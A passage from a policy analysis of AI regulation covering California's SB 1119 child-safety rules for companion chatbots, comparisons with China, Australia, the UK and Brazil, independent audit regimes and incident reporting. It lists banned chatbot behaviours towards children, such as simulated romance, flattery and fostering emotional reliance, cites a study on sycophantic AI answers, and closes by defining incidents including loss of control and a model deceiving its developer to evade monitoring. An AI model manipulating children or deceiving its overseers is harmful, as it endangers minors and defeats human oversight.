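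The statute doesn't set a level of risk that would stop a release. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised by CalMatters (2026), included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but legislators removed it. Service B could therefore assess its companion honestly, take reasonable measures, and lawfully release it even if a serious risk remained.

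### Settings that only a parent can change

SB 1119 sets four defaults for users under 18:

- The chatbot does not carry information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use is limited to two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

A parent with a linked account can adjust each of these defaults, and can block access entirely for a child under 16. Without a linked account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old whose parents take no interest is limited to two hours a day, even if he uses the chatbot mostly to practise Spanish.

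The industry group TechNet objected that these limits treat a general assistant used for schoolwork like a product designed for companionship. The objection is reasonable, because the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to cover Service A. Teenagers can also easily get around the limits by switching to another company's chatbot after two hours on the first.

The rule on memory was harder to settle. A companion that remembers a child's secrets can seem more like a friend, which is part of the danger. But OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter supporting the bill, argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and give better help with learning. The final text partly reflects this view, because information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory. Service B could therefore keep a note that a 13-year-old had talked about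 self-harm.

The rules are more flexible for users aged 16 and 17, who can reopen saved conversations provided the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The chatbot's memory may even be on by default if the operator has effective controls, for example to prevent the chatbot from returning to topics identified as risky.

### What the chatbot may not do

The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Some involve sexual content or encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot may not express or simulate romantic interest, claim to be human or conscious, or claim a special understanding of the child. It also may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks, ask for gifts to keep the relationship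 going, or tell the child to hide its use from parents.

Parents can't waive any of these rules. The duty is to take reasonable measures, so a single bad reply doesn't automatically break the law. This is the main difference from AB 1064, under which a chatbot could have been kept from minors just because it was foreseeably capable of such behaviour.

Some evidence supports the rule against excessive flattery. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers approved of deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, and users came to trust flattering systems more. The study concerned users in general, so it can't show how large the effect is for teenagers.

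The rule on emotional support will be hard to apply. Suppose a boy tells Service B's companion that he has nobody else to talk to. A cold refusal might hurt him, but an offer to always be there could encourage the reliance the law is meant to prevent. The companion can probably listen and then ask whether there is a teacher or relative he trusts. The statute also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

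### When a child is in danger

The operator needs a documented protocol to reduce the risk that its chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm to a child. The protocol has to include a clear referral to a crisis service.

If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) or an equivalent, or do both. An operator that chooses to notify a parent must do so as soon as practicable, unless this could seriously endanger the child, and must tell the child that it is doing so. The final text on GovBuddy lets operators provide the helpline connection instead of alerting parents, although CalMatters reported that they must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

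Notifying a parent lets somebody in the house act, but it can also go badly. A child may be hiding distress from a violent father, and a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell his parents may stop confiding in it. The June version of the bill required notice to parents with linked accounts within 12 hours whenever there was a substantial risk of any covered harm, which would have produced many more alerts. Under the final version, many operators will probably choose the helpline connection because it spares them any judgement about the family.

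When the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can.

### Children's data and advertising

An operator may not sell personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only to provide the service, protect safety or security, or meet legal obligations, apart from a few uses that the law allows elsewhere. The statute doesn't mention training models on children's conversations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had asked for an explicit ban. Without one, operators may argue that training is necessary to maintain the service.

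An operator can legally show a child labelled advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and interest in goods expressed during that session. It can't use personal information from a chat or data about the child's activity on other companies' services to target the child. For example, if a girl asks Service B's companion about running shoes, the operator can show her a labelled shoe advertisement, but if she says she hates her body, it can't use this to sell her a diet plan.

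### Parental consent and design duties in other countries

California leaves time limits and memory to parents but withholds romance and flattery from every child. Other countries divide these decisions differently.

| Place | How the company establishes age | What a parent or guardian decides | What applies whatever the parent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1119) | Device signal, or another reasonable check | Memory, notifications, time limits | Fourteen banned behaviours, limits on data and advertising |
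| China | The service must recognise likely minors | Consent to emotional companionship, usage controls | Minors' mode and crisis intervention |
| Australia | Age assurance before access to restricted material | Nothing about restricted material | Companions must keep sexual and self-harm material from minors |
| UK | "Highly effective" age assurance for pornography and some other content | Nothing about that content | Services must keep that content from children |
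| Brazil | Reliable checks for adult content, plus signals from devices and app stores | App downloads, supervision of social media accounts | Protective defaults, no advertising based on profiling |

China's rules on human-like services give guardians the largest role, combining a minors' mode with guardian consent and emergency contacts. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025, a service would collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details when a minor registered, and obtain explicit consent before offering emotional companionship. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and prevent spending. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, a human employee would take over the conversation and contact the guardian. These measures could save lives, but they would give the company and the guardian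 a close view of a teenager's private conversations.

Australia's industry codes protect children through the design of the service. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered the one covering AI companions in September 2025. If a companion could produce sexually explicit conversation or encourage self-harm, its operator must keep such material from children, even when a parent has given permission, and must use age assurance where necessary.

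Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom requires age checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but sets no numerical pass mark. It accepts methods such as photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks, but not a box that users tick to say they are over 18. Whether a service must check ages depends on its content, so a 13-year-old could become intensely attached to a text-only AI companion that doesn't have to run such a check. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over its age checks for pornography.

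Brazil uses both methods. Its statute prohibits companies from relying on self-declared age for content unsuitable for minors. Children need a parent's consent to download apps, and social media accounts of children under 16 must be linked to a guardian's. Companies may not use profiling or emotional analysis to target advertising at children. Many of these rules would apply to Service B if it attracted Brazilian teenagers, although they were not written specifically for chatbots.

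Parental consent lets families set their own limits, which may reasonably differ between a mature 17-year-old and a troubled one. But consent protects a child only as well as the parent understands the product. Design duties on platforms also protect children whose parents are absent or careless, so they are better suited to dangers such as simulated romance.

### Privacy and free-speech objections

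EFF opposes all age checks because companies can leak or misuse the data and because a check links a person's identity to what they do online. It acknowledges that California's age signal requires only a declared age, but expects fines to push operating-system companies and app stores towards identity documents and face scans. The law's protection for good-faith errors makes this less likely. The worry is more serious for users who send no signal, because an operator then has to show that its own check is accurate.

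Another privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that age checks can be acceptable. Its *SB 976 Hearing Comment* (2025) recommends putting privacy ahead of accuracy, since an adult wrongly treated as a child can appeal or try another method. Its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) praise the proposed California rules for protecting both privacy and speech. EPIC's argument about appeals works well for adults but much less well for children mistaken for adults, who have no reason to appeal.

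The proposed rules require companies to delete age-check data as soon as it has served its purpose, and allow them to use it only to comply with SB 976. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) points out that the statute also allows companies to use the data to comply with other applicable laws. If the final rules keep the narrower wording, Service B may be unsure whether it can use one check for both SB 976 and SB 1119.

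The constitutional objection comes mainly from industry. In its *Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, asks California to hold companies responsible only for users they actually know are minors, which would bring back the weakness of SB 243. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites, but states may already keep pornography from minors, while most of what a chatbot tells a 15-year-old is lawful for him to read. A federal appeals court has also upheld SB 976, but Biometric Update's *California seeks input on bill applying age assurance rules to social media* reports that the court treated age assurance as outside the case.

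The Assembly committee's staff answered a related objection, that limits on a chatbot's replies restrict speech. They cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI system has no free-speech rights of its own. But Sunstein adds that restricting its output can still violate people's rights. An adult who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness without identifying herself has an interest in doing so even if the chatbot has no rights. SB 1119 is easier to defend than a ban because it keeps chatbots available to children and gives browser-based services a way to avoid checking ages.

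### Objections about cost and vagueness

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five business groups, welcomed the reuse of the age signal, which spares companies from building a second system. But it opposed the March version of the bill unless legislators amended it. The groups argued that yearly assessments effectively required companies to foresee every future harm. They also warned that publishing detailed assessments would supply evidence for lawsuits and make companies less candid.

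Legislators addressed several of these objections. The final law requires an assessment for each new or substantially modified chatbot, not every year. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, and a similar assessment made under another law can count. The operator needs to publish only a high-level child safety policy, but must still test its safety controls with children and parents every two years, starting by January 2028.

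The Chamber's complaint about the "reasonable child" remains unresolved. Emotional resilience varies widely between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and between two children of the same age. American courts have long compared a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of similar age and experience, but they have usually judged how carefully a child behaved, which is easier than judging how much distress a conversation would cause. Service B would be wise to test its companion separately for each age bracket and record why it considered the results acceptable.

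American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. The audit exemption until 2032 partly addresses this concern, but no similar exemption covers the risk assessment, the crisis protocol or parental controls. Service B can probably afford them. A start-up with three employees may prefer to exclude minors, as Character.AI decided to do in 2025 after several families sued it.

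## Commissioning an independent audit

Service A's owner earns too much to qualify for the exemption that spares Service B from an audit until 2032. If Service A admits teenagers, Illinois law will require an audit of how it manages catastrophic risk, and SB 1119 will require another of how it protects children. Service C's network will need a third kind of audit once the European Commission designates it under the Digital Services Act. In each case the company chooses and pays the auditor.

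| Law | When the audit is due | What the auditor judges | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Every year from 1 January 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures | The public and the state get a redacted report within 30 days |
| California SB 1119 | By 1 January 2029, then every two years, and before some modifications | Whether the operator set up and followed policies that meet the child-safety rules | The attorney general gets a summary within 30 business days, and the public a shorter one within 90 days |
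| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | At least once a year | Whether the platform met its duties under the Act and kept to any codes of conduct it signed | Regulators get the report on completion, and the public a version without confidential parts within three months |

### When the first audits fall due

In Illinois, a large developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. This matters in the first year because the framework and audit duties start on the same day. An auditor who started and finished in January 2028 would find a plan but almost no record of anyone following it. Service A's owner would learn more by signing the contract in January and asking for the report in the autumn.

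The first audit deadline under SB 1119 is 1 January 2029, for chatbots already on the market. An operator that launches its first companion chatbot after that date needs the audit before launch, when the auditor can examine only preparations. Operators must also get another audit before making any substantial modification that their risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

That last trigger depends on the judgment of the operator's own staff. Suppose Service A wants to add voice calls. If its staff conclude that a warm voice will make children more attached to the chatbot, the launch has to wait for an auditor. If they conclude that it makes no difference, the launch can go ahead, and the next regular auditor may not examine their reasoning for up to two years. The staff therefore have some incentive to find no increase in attachment.

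Service B's exemption ends on 1 January 2032, when the audit section begins to apply to every operator that admits children, whatever its revenue. But the audit deadline in the final text on GovBuddy is still 1 January 2029, or the chatbot's launch if that is later, and both dates will have passed for Service B. The statute has no grace period for newly covered companies. Unless legislators fix this, Service B should finish its first audit by the end of 2031.

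Under the Digital Services Act, the heavier duties start four months after the Commission notifies a platform of its designation. The first audit report must be complete within a year after those duties start.

### Who may carry out the audit

All three laws are meant to keep the auditor independent of the company, but to different degrees. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists.

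Under Article 37, an auditor may not have provided related non-audit services to the platform in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The Illinois Act does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, and it does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

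An auditor that also does consulting work for a client stands to lose more than the audit fee if it delivers bad news. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. Service A's owner could avoid this problem and make its audit more credible by writing the EU limits into its Illinois contract.

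### AB 1405 and the two versions of SB 1119

California's rules on auditors are mostly in a separate law, AB 1405. Legislators finished SB 1119 without knowing whether AB 1405 would also become law, so they wrote two versions of the audit section, both numbered 21814. The first contains its own rules on auditor independence and competence, and applies only if AB 1405 fails to take effect by 1 January 2027. Otherwise, the second version applies, which leaves those rules out.

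CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. If the law takes effect on the usual date of 1 January, the second version applies.

AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit. It regulates the people who sell audits, in these ways:

- The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering.
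- A registered auditor may not look for or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. It must also decline the work if it has any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that it followed the law's requirements.
- It may not prevent its employees from blowing the whistle or retaliate against those who do.
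- Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. Under the final rule, an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job at the company within days of signing a favourable report.

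Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The board also investigates complaints about their AI audits. This is sensible for questions of professional conduct, but the board has little experience judging whether someone tested a chatbot properly.

The second version of SB 1119 also drops the first version's requirements that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury and that the report list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the audit's methods. The signed statement in AB 1405 fills part of this gap, although that bill's official summary does not mention perjury.

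The first child-safety audits are due on the same day that registration becomes compulsory, so most companies will have to commission them in 2028. An auditor working that year may not be registered, in which case AB 1405's independence rules, which apply to registered auditors, may not cover it. SB 1119 would require an "independent third-party auditor" but would barely define the term. Service A's owner should put AB 1405's rules into the contract and choose an auditor that intends to register.

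The scheme will also cost money to run. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. Registration fees are meant to help cover this, but with few auditors paying them, either the fees would be high or the state would have to pay much of the cost.

### SB 813 and independent verification organisations

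A registry identifies auditors but does not define a good audit. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the new laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, though the standards themselves still have to be written.

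Under the June 2026 version of the bill, the state would set up a seven-member commission by July 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The members would be one person from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the Board of Accountancy, and the attorney general. The president and the attorney general could each send someone in their place.

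The commission would write two kinds of standard. Auditors would use a minimum compliance standard to decide whether a system meets California law. An advanced safety standard would be for systems that go well beyond the law, and would cover matters such as whether a system's remaining risk is appropriate for its users. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, and the commission would review all its standards at least once a year.

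Only auditors that the state designates as independent verification organisations could assess a system against an advanced standard. The committee calls them "super-auditors". Before designating an auditor, the state would check that it can identify foreseeable risks in a working system and judge whether the system will stay safe.

Companies have little obvious reason to pay for the advanced assessment. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. The June 2026 version offered no such protection, and under it, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. Unless insurers or large customers ask for the assessment, it will probably attract mainly companies that are already careful.

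### What the auditor may see

The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. SB 1119 refers more narrowly to "documentation", which a company could read as excluding a version of the chatbot for the auditor's own tests. Article 37 is the broadest, requiring the platform to give access to all relevant data and premises and to answer oral and written questions.

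Both US laws let the company impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or a requirement to read them on its premises. These rules make sense because a stolen description of how Service A protects its model weights would help someone steal them. But an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to support her conclusions months later. The parties could reasonably agree to let her take notes if they stay in a locked room at the company.

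### An audit of Service A

In the autumn of 2028, the Illinois auditor might examine Service A as follows:

1. **List the promises.** She reads the unredacted framework and writes down everything the company undertook to do. One promise is to test each new model for help with biological weapons and have two outside groups repeat the tests.
2. **Follow one launch through the records.** She checks which version the staff tested, when managers saw the results, and whether the stronger filters were running before the public got access.
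3. **Sample the smaller decisions.** The company made 400 updates during the year, and for each one somebody should have recorded whether it was substantial enough to need a new transparency report. She picks 40 at random.
4. **Check who can reach the weights.** The framework may limit access to 50 named employees. The access logs show whether anybody else copied the files.
5. **Compare the reports on internal use.** She sets the summaries that the company sent to the state against its internal assessments.
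6. **Interview the people in charge.** The Act requires her to assess whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for these controls and the power to carry it out. A head of safety who has never been able to delay a launch may have the title without the power.
7. **Read the company's public statements.** The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she compares them with what she has found.

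The sample in the third step can miss rare failures. If staff skipped the record for 20 of the 400 updates, a sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If they skipped it for only four, the chance falls to about one in three. She should therefore separately check the few updates that matter most, such as those that gave the model new tools.

The clause limits the audit to the section on frameworks and disclosures, although Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework's plan for handling incidents, but need not check whether it reported each one on time. Oddly, a federal law can replace the Illinois Act only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well. The FRONTIER Act might meet that condition. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,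 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill, introduced in July, would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting.

The child-safety auditor would examine how Service A establishes ages, whether a 14-year-old without a linked parent keeps the default time limits, and how the crisis protocol works. SB 1119 accepts an audit made under another law if its scope is substantially similar, but an audit of biological and cyberattack risks clearly doesn't meet that test. One firm could do both audits, although it would need two quite different teams.

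### Checking procedures and testing the model

Most of the work on that list is checking whether the company did what it promised. Testing how the model behaves is a separate task, and a company can pass one and fail the other.

The Assembly committee recalls a flight-booking system that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The system put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive, and the airline's president told Congress that this was why it was created. An auditor would have had to run searches and compare the flights to see the harm, because checking the system against the company's plans would have shown it working as intended.

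Illinois and SB 1119 both require an audit of procedures, although SB 1119's auditor must also describe the company's tests of whether its safeguards work. Neither law requires the auditor to question the chatbot. If Service A's framework relied on an easy biology test that could not reveal dangerous knowledge, the auditor could still truthfully report full compliance. She could recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the Act does not require her to assess whether the framework is any good.

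The EU asks more of platform auditors. Under the Commission's detailed rules for Article 37, they must reach a reasonable level of assurance, and their tests can include experiments on the platform's algorithms. An auditor of Service C's network could upload photographs of consenting adults and try to generate nude versions, to test whether the safeguards against this work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, outside evaluators test the model but don't certify that the company obeyed the law, which is the opposite of the Illinois Act's approach.

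Audits of procedures are still useful because they can catch a company that tested one version and released another, or that dropped a promised safeguard to meet a launch date. Testing only the finished model would probably miss both. A sensible buyer would also ask for at least a few direct tests of the model, especially where the auditor doubts the company's own results.

### What the report says and who reads it

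An Illinois audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and make recommendations. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and a short summary. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no clear right to the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so it would be available if a court ordered the company to produce it.

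Under SB 1119 the public sees much less. The operator writes the attorney general a summary that must cover the auditor's main findings, including material deviations. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain the report itself only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information from it. The report remains confidential, but the attorney general can use it for enforcement.

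This leaves a company in charge of describing its own faults. Suppose the auditor writes that the crisis protocol failed in 9 of the 60 cases she reviewed, and the company's summary mentions "some inconsistencies in crisis referrals". The officer might honestly consider that accurate, but an attorney general who reads only the summary may see no reason to ask for more. It would be better for the auditor to write the summary, and nothing in SB 1119 prevents a company from arranging this.

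Of the three, only Article 37 requires the audited company to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a time for carrying them out. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. A developer in Illinois can publish the recommendations and ignore them, though the next auditor may note this. SB 1119 does not require recommendations.

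### China and Vietnam

Since January 2024, Chinese rules have required companies that handle minors' personal information to audit their compliance with data law every year and report the results to the authorities. The December 2025 draft rules on human-like services repeated this requirement for AI companions. Service B would therefore need a yearly audit in China long before it needs one in California.

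However, the company may do this audit itself, so it is not necessarily independent. Under separate rules in force since May 2025, officials can order a company to hire an outside professional body to do the audit if its data processing seriously threatens people's rights or a large leak occurs. The same body may not audit the same company more than three times in a row. These Chinese audits cover how a company collects, stores and shares a child's data, so they would not reveal that an AI companion encourages a lonely teenager to stop seeing his friends.

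Vietnam's pre-launch checks on high-risk systems concern the system more than the company. An outside body must assess some listed systems, while providers can assess others themselves. Cooley sees the same interest in independent review behind the laws of Vietnam and Illinois. But the difference in timing is important, because an auditor in Vietnam can stop a faulty system from reaching the public, while one in Illinois usually describes what the company did with a model people already use.

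### What the EU's platform audits have found

The first reports under Article 37 came out in late November 2024 and covered the large platforms and search engines that the Commission had designated in April 2023. A second round followed a year later. These audits are the closest precedent for those Service A faces, because well-known firms examined very large technology companies under a new law that nobody had yet interpreted.

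Readers learn little from an audit's overall opinion. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms received a negative opinion even though their auditors found they complied with most of the rules. A platform that filed one report late could get the same result as a platform that ignored the risks to children. To learn more, readers have to go through the conclusions on each duty, in documents that can run to hundreds of pages.

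Auditors also lacked a common standard. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" and "diligent" manner but doesn't specify a number of hours. Some auditors measured a platform largely against its own benchmarks, so a company with modest targets could do better than a more ambitious one. Two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same duty because they read the law differently.

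The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks caused the most difficulty. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment covering the required subjects, but will find it much harder to judge whether the assessment was right about, say, a recommendation system's effect on teenagers' mental health. Civil-society groups complained that auditors had concentrated on whether a process existed.

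The scope of the audits was also disputed. In several reports, the auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors understandably do not want to contradict a regulator, but the Commission tends to investigate the most serious problems, so the reports lacked an independent view where readers most needed one. Illinois could avoid this by stating in guidance that an open investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

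The audits have still been useful because each platform has had to name the duties it did not meet and publish a plan for meeting them. Outsiders can compare that plan with the following year's report.

### What New York City's hiring audits have found

New York City offers a less encouraging precedent. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If the tool picks 30% of the men and 24% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8.

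The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though doing so would invite a discrimination suit under other laws.

Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such software, or has decided that its software is exempt because a manager has the final say.

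In the same year, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

The city did little to check compliance. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

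The Illinois and California laws avoid part of this problem because they define the companies they cover largely by computing power, revenue or what the chatbot can do. Service A's owner would struggle to argue that it earns less than $500 million. But the comptroller's finding applies to any audit law. Someone in government has to read the reports and ask why any are missing.

### When the client pays the auditor

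A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. The ban on fees that depend on the result still leaves auditors with a reason to be lenient, because they hope to get next year's contract.

Good evidence on this point comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. It covered 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely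 that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging a safety framework. This probably makes auditors' bias toward their clients a worse problem for AI, since an auditor who wants to please her client can do so more easily when nobody can repeat the measurement.

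Defenders of having companies pay their own auditors point out that financial auditing works the same way and that investors still rely on it. But financial auditors face an established regulator, investor lawsuits and a decades-old system of professional discipline. AB 1405's registry is a first step towards similar accountability. Illinois has no registry, so a bad auditor there mainly risks its reputation.

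### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, its representative argued that AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

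The Chamber is right about the current state of the field. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no standards for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted. California's SB 813 is meant to address this, but its commission will have at most about 18 months before the first child-safety audits are due, and Illinois audits begin a year before that. The first reports will probably differ from one another as much as the EU's did.

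Waiting for standards before requiring audits can also delay the standards, because professions usually develop them by doing the work and arguing about the results, and companies have little reason to pay for audits until a law requires them. Anthropic took a cautious view in 2024. The Assembly committee quotes the company as saying that the right standards were not obvious and that people would have to learn by building a trial system. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and authority for the government to block unsafe ones.

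The shortage of people may be less severe than it sounds, because only a handful of companies meet the Illinois thresholds and the state needs only a few competent teams. Independence is harder to secure in such a small field. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, are themselves an example. By the time their report appeared in November 2026, one of them had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California agency that handles reports under SB 53, and one of their advisers had joined OpenAI. None of these moves was improper, but an auditor in this field may well be examining former or future colleagues.

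### Secrecy and candour

People who want more of an audit published argue that a confidential one can't reassure anyone. A parent choosing a chatbot for her daughter will see only the operator's high-level summary, which the operator can write in soothing terms. Companies answer that publishing the full report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the safeguards are weak.

Companies less often mention their concern that an audit could be used against them. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. If staff expect their frank remarks to be used in court, they may tell the auditor less. The confidentiality in SB 1119 partly addresses this concern, but it also limits what the public can learn.

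Anthropic has proposed a different compromise, which the committee also describes. A developer would give an independent evaluator the unredacted version of its latest risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish her own review, saying whether the developer's analysis was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether she disagreed with its main claims. She could not reveal confidential details, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what she published.

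This seems better than either US law. The public would get the judgement of an evaluator who had read the whole document, while the dangerous details stayed private. It would also discourage excessive redaction, because the evaluator could say if a company had blacked out something merely embarrassing.

### Placing evaluators inside companies

A new California bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would go further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced it on 7 December 2026. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the bill would strengthen SB 53 by requiring large frontier developers to accept "state-assigned embedded evaluators".

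The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, regardless of its revenue, so it would cover a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells little. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses.

Embedded evaluators would address two of the objections to ordinary audits. The state would assign them, so a developer could not choose a lenient one, and they would be present while decisions were being made. A yearly auditor of Service A might learn in October that managers had overruled the safety team in March. An embedded evaluator could learn of it the same week, before the launch, and could also watch how the company uses a model internally, which the public never sees.

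In other industries, American regulators already station staff inside the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and bank examiners have long worked inside the largest banks. The main danger is that inspectors who work alongside a company's staff every day can come to see things as the staff do, so the nuclear regulator normally limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. The limit should probably be much shorter in AI, because a developer could offer a good evaluator several times her public salary.

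Security is a reasonable objection, since every extra person with access to unreleased models is another possible source of leaks, and developers are likely to demand strict vetting. Embedding evaluators would also worsen the shortage of experts, because an embedded evaluator works at one company all year while an outside auditor can serve several.

Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it, and he reports that some OpenAI employees support it. The bill is still only a proposal. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, so the text could change a great deal before any vote. Service A's owner should meanwhile prepare for the Illinois audit, which is already law. In 2028 an outside auditor will want records such as test logs and the reasons for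 each launch decision, and an embedded evaluator would ask for the same records at the start.

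## Reporting a safety incident on time

Incident-reporting laws give a company between one hour and 15 days to tell an authority about a failure, while an auditor may examine it a year after it happened. The company first has to decide whether the event fits the law's definition of an incident, then work out when it knew enough for the deadline to start.

### What counts as a reportable incident

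California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, which appear for California in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
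- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

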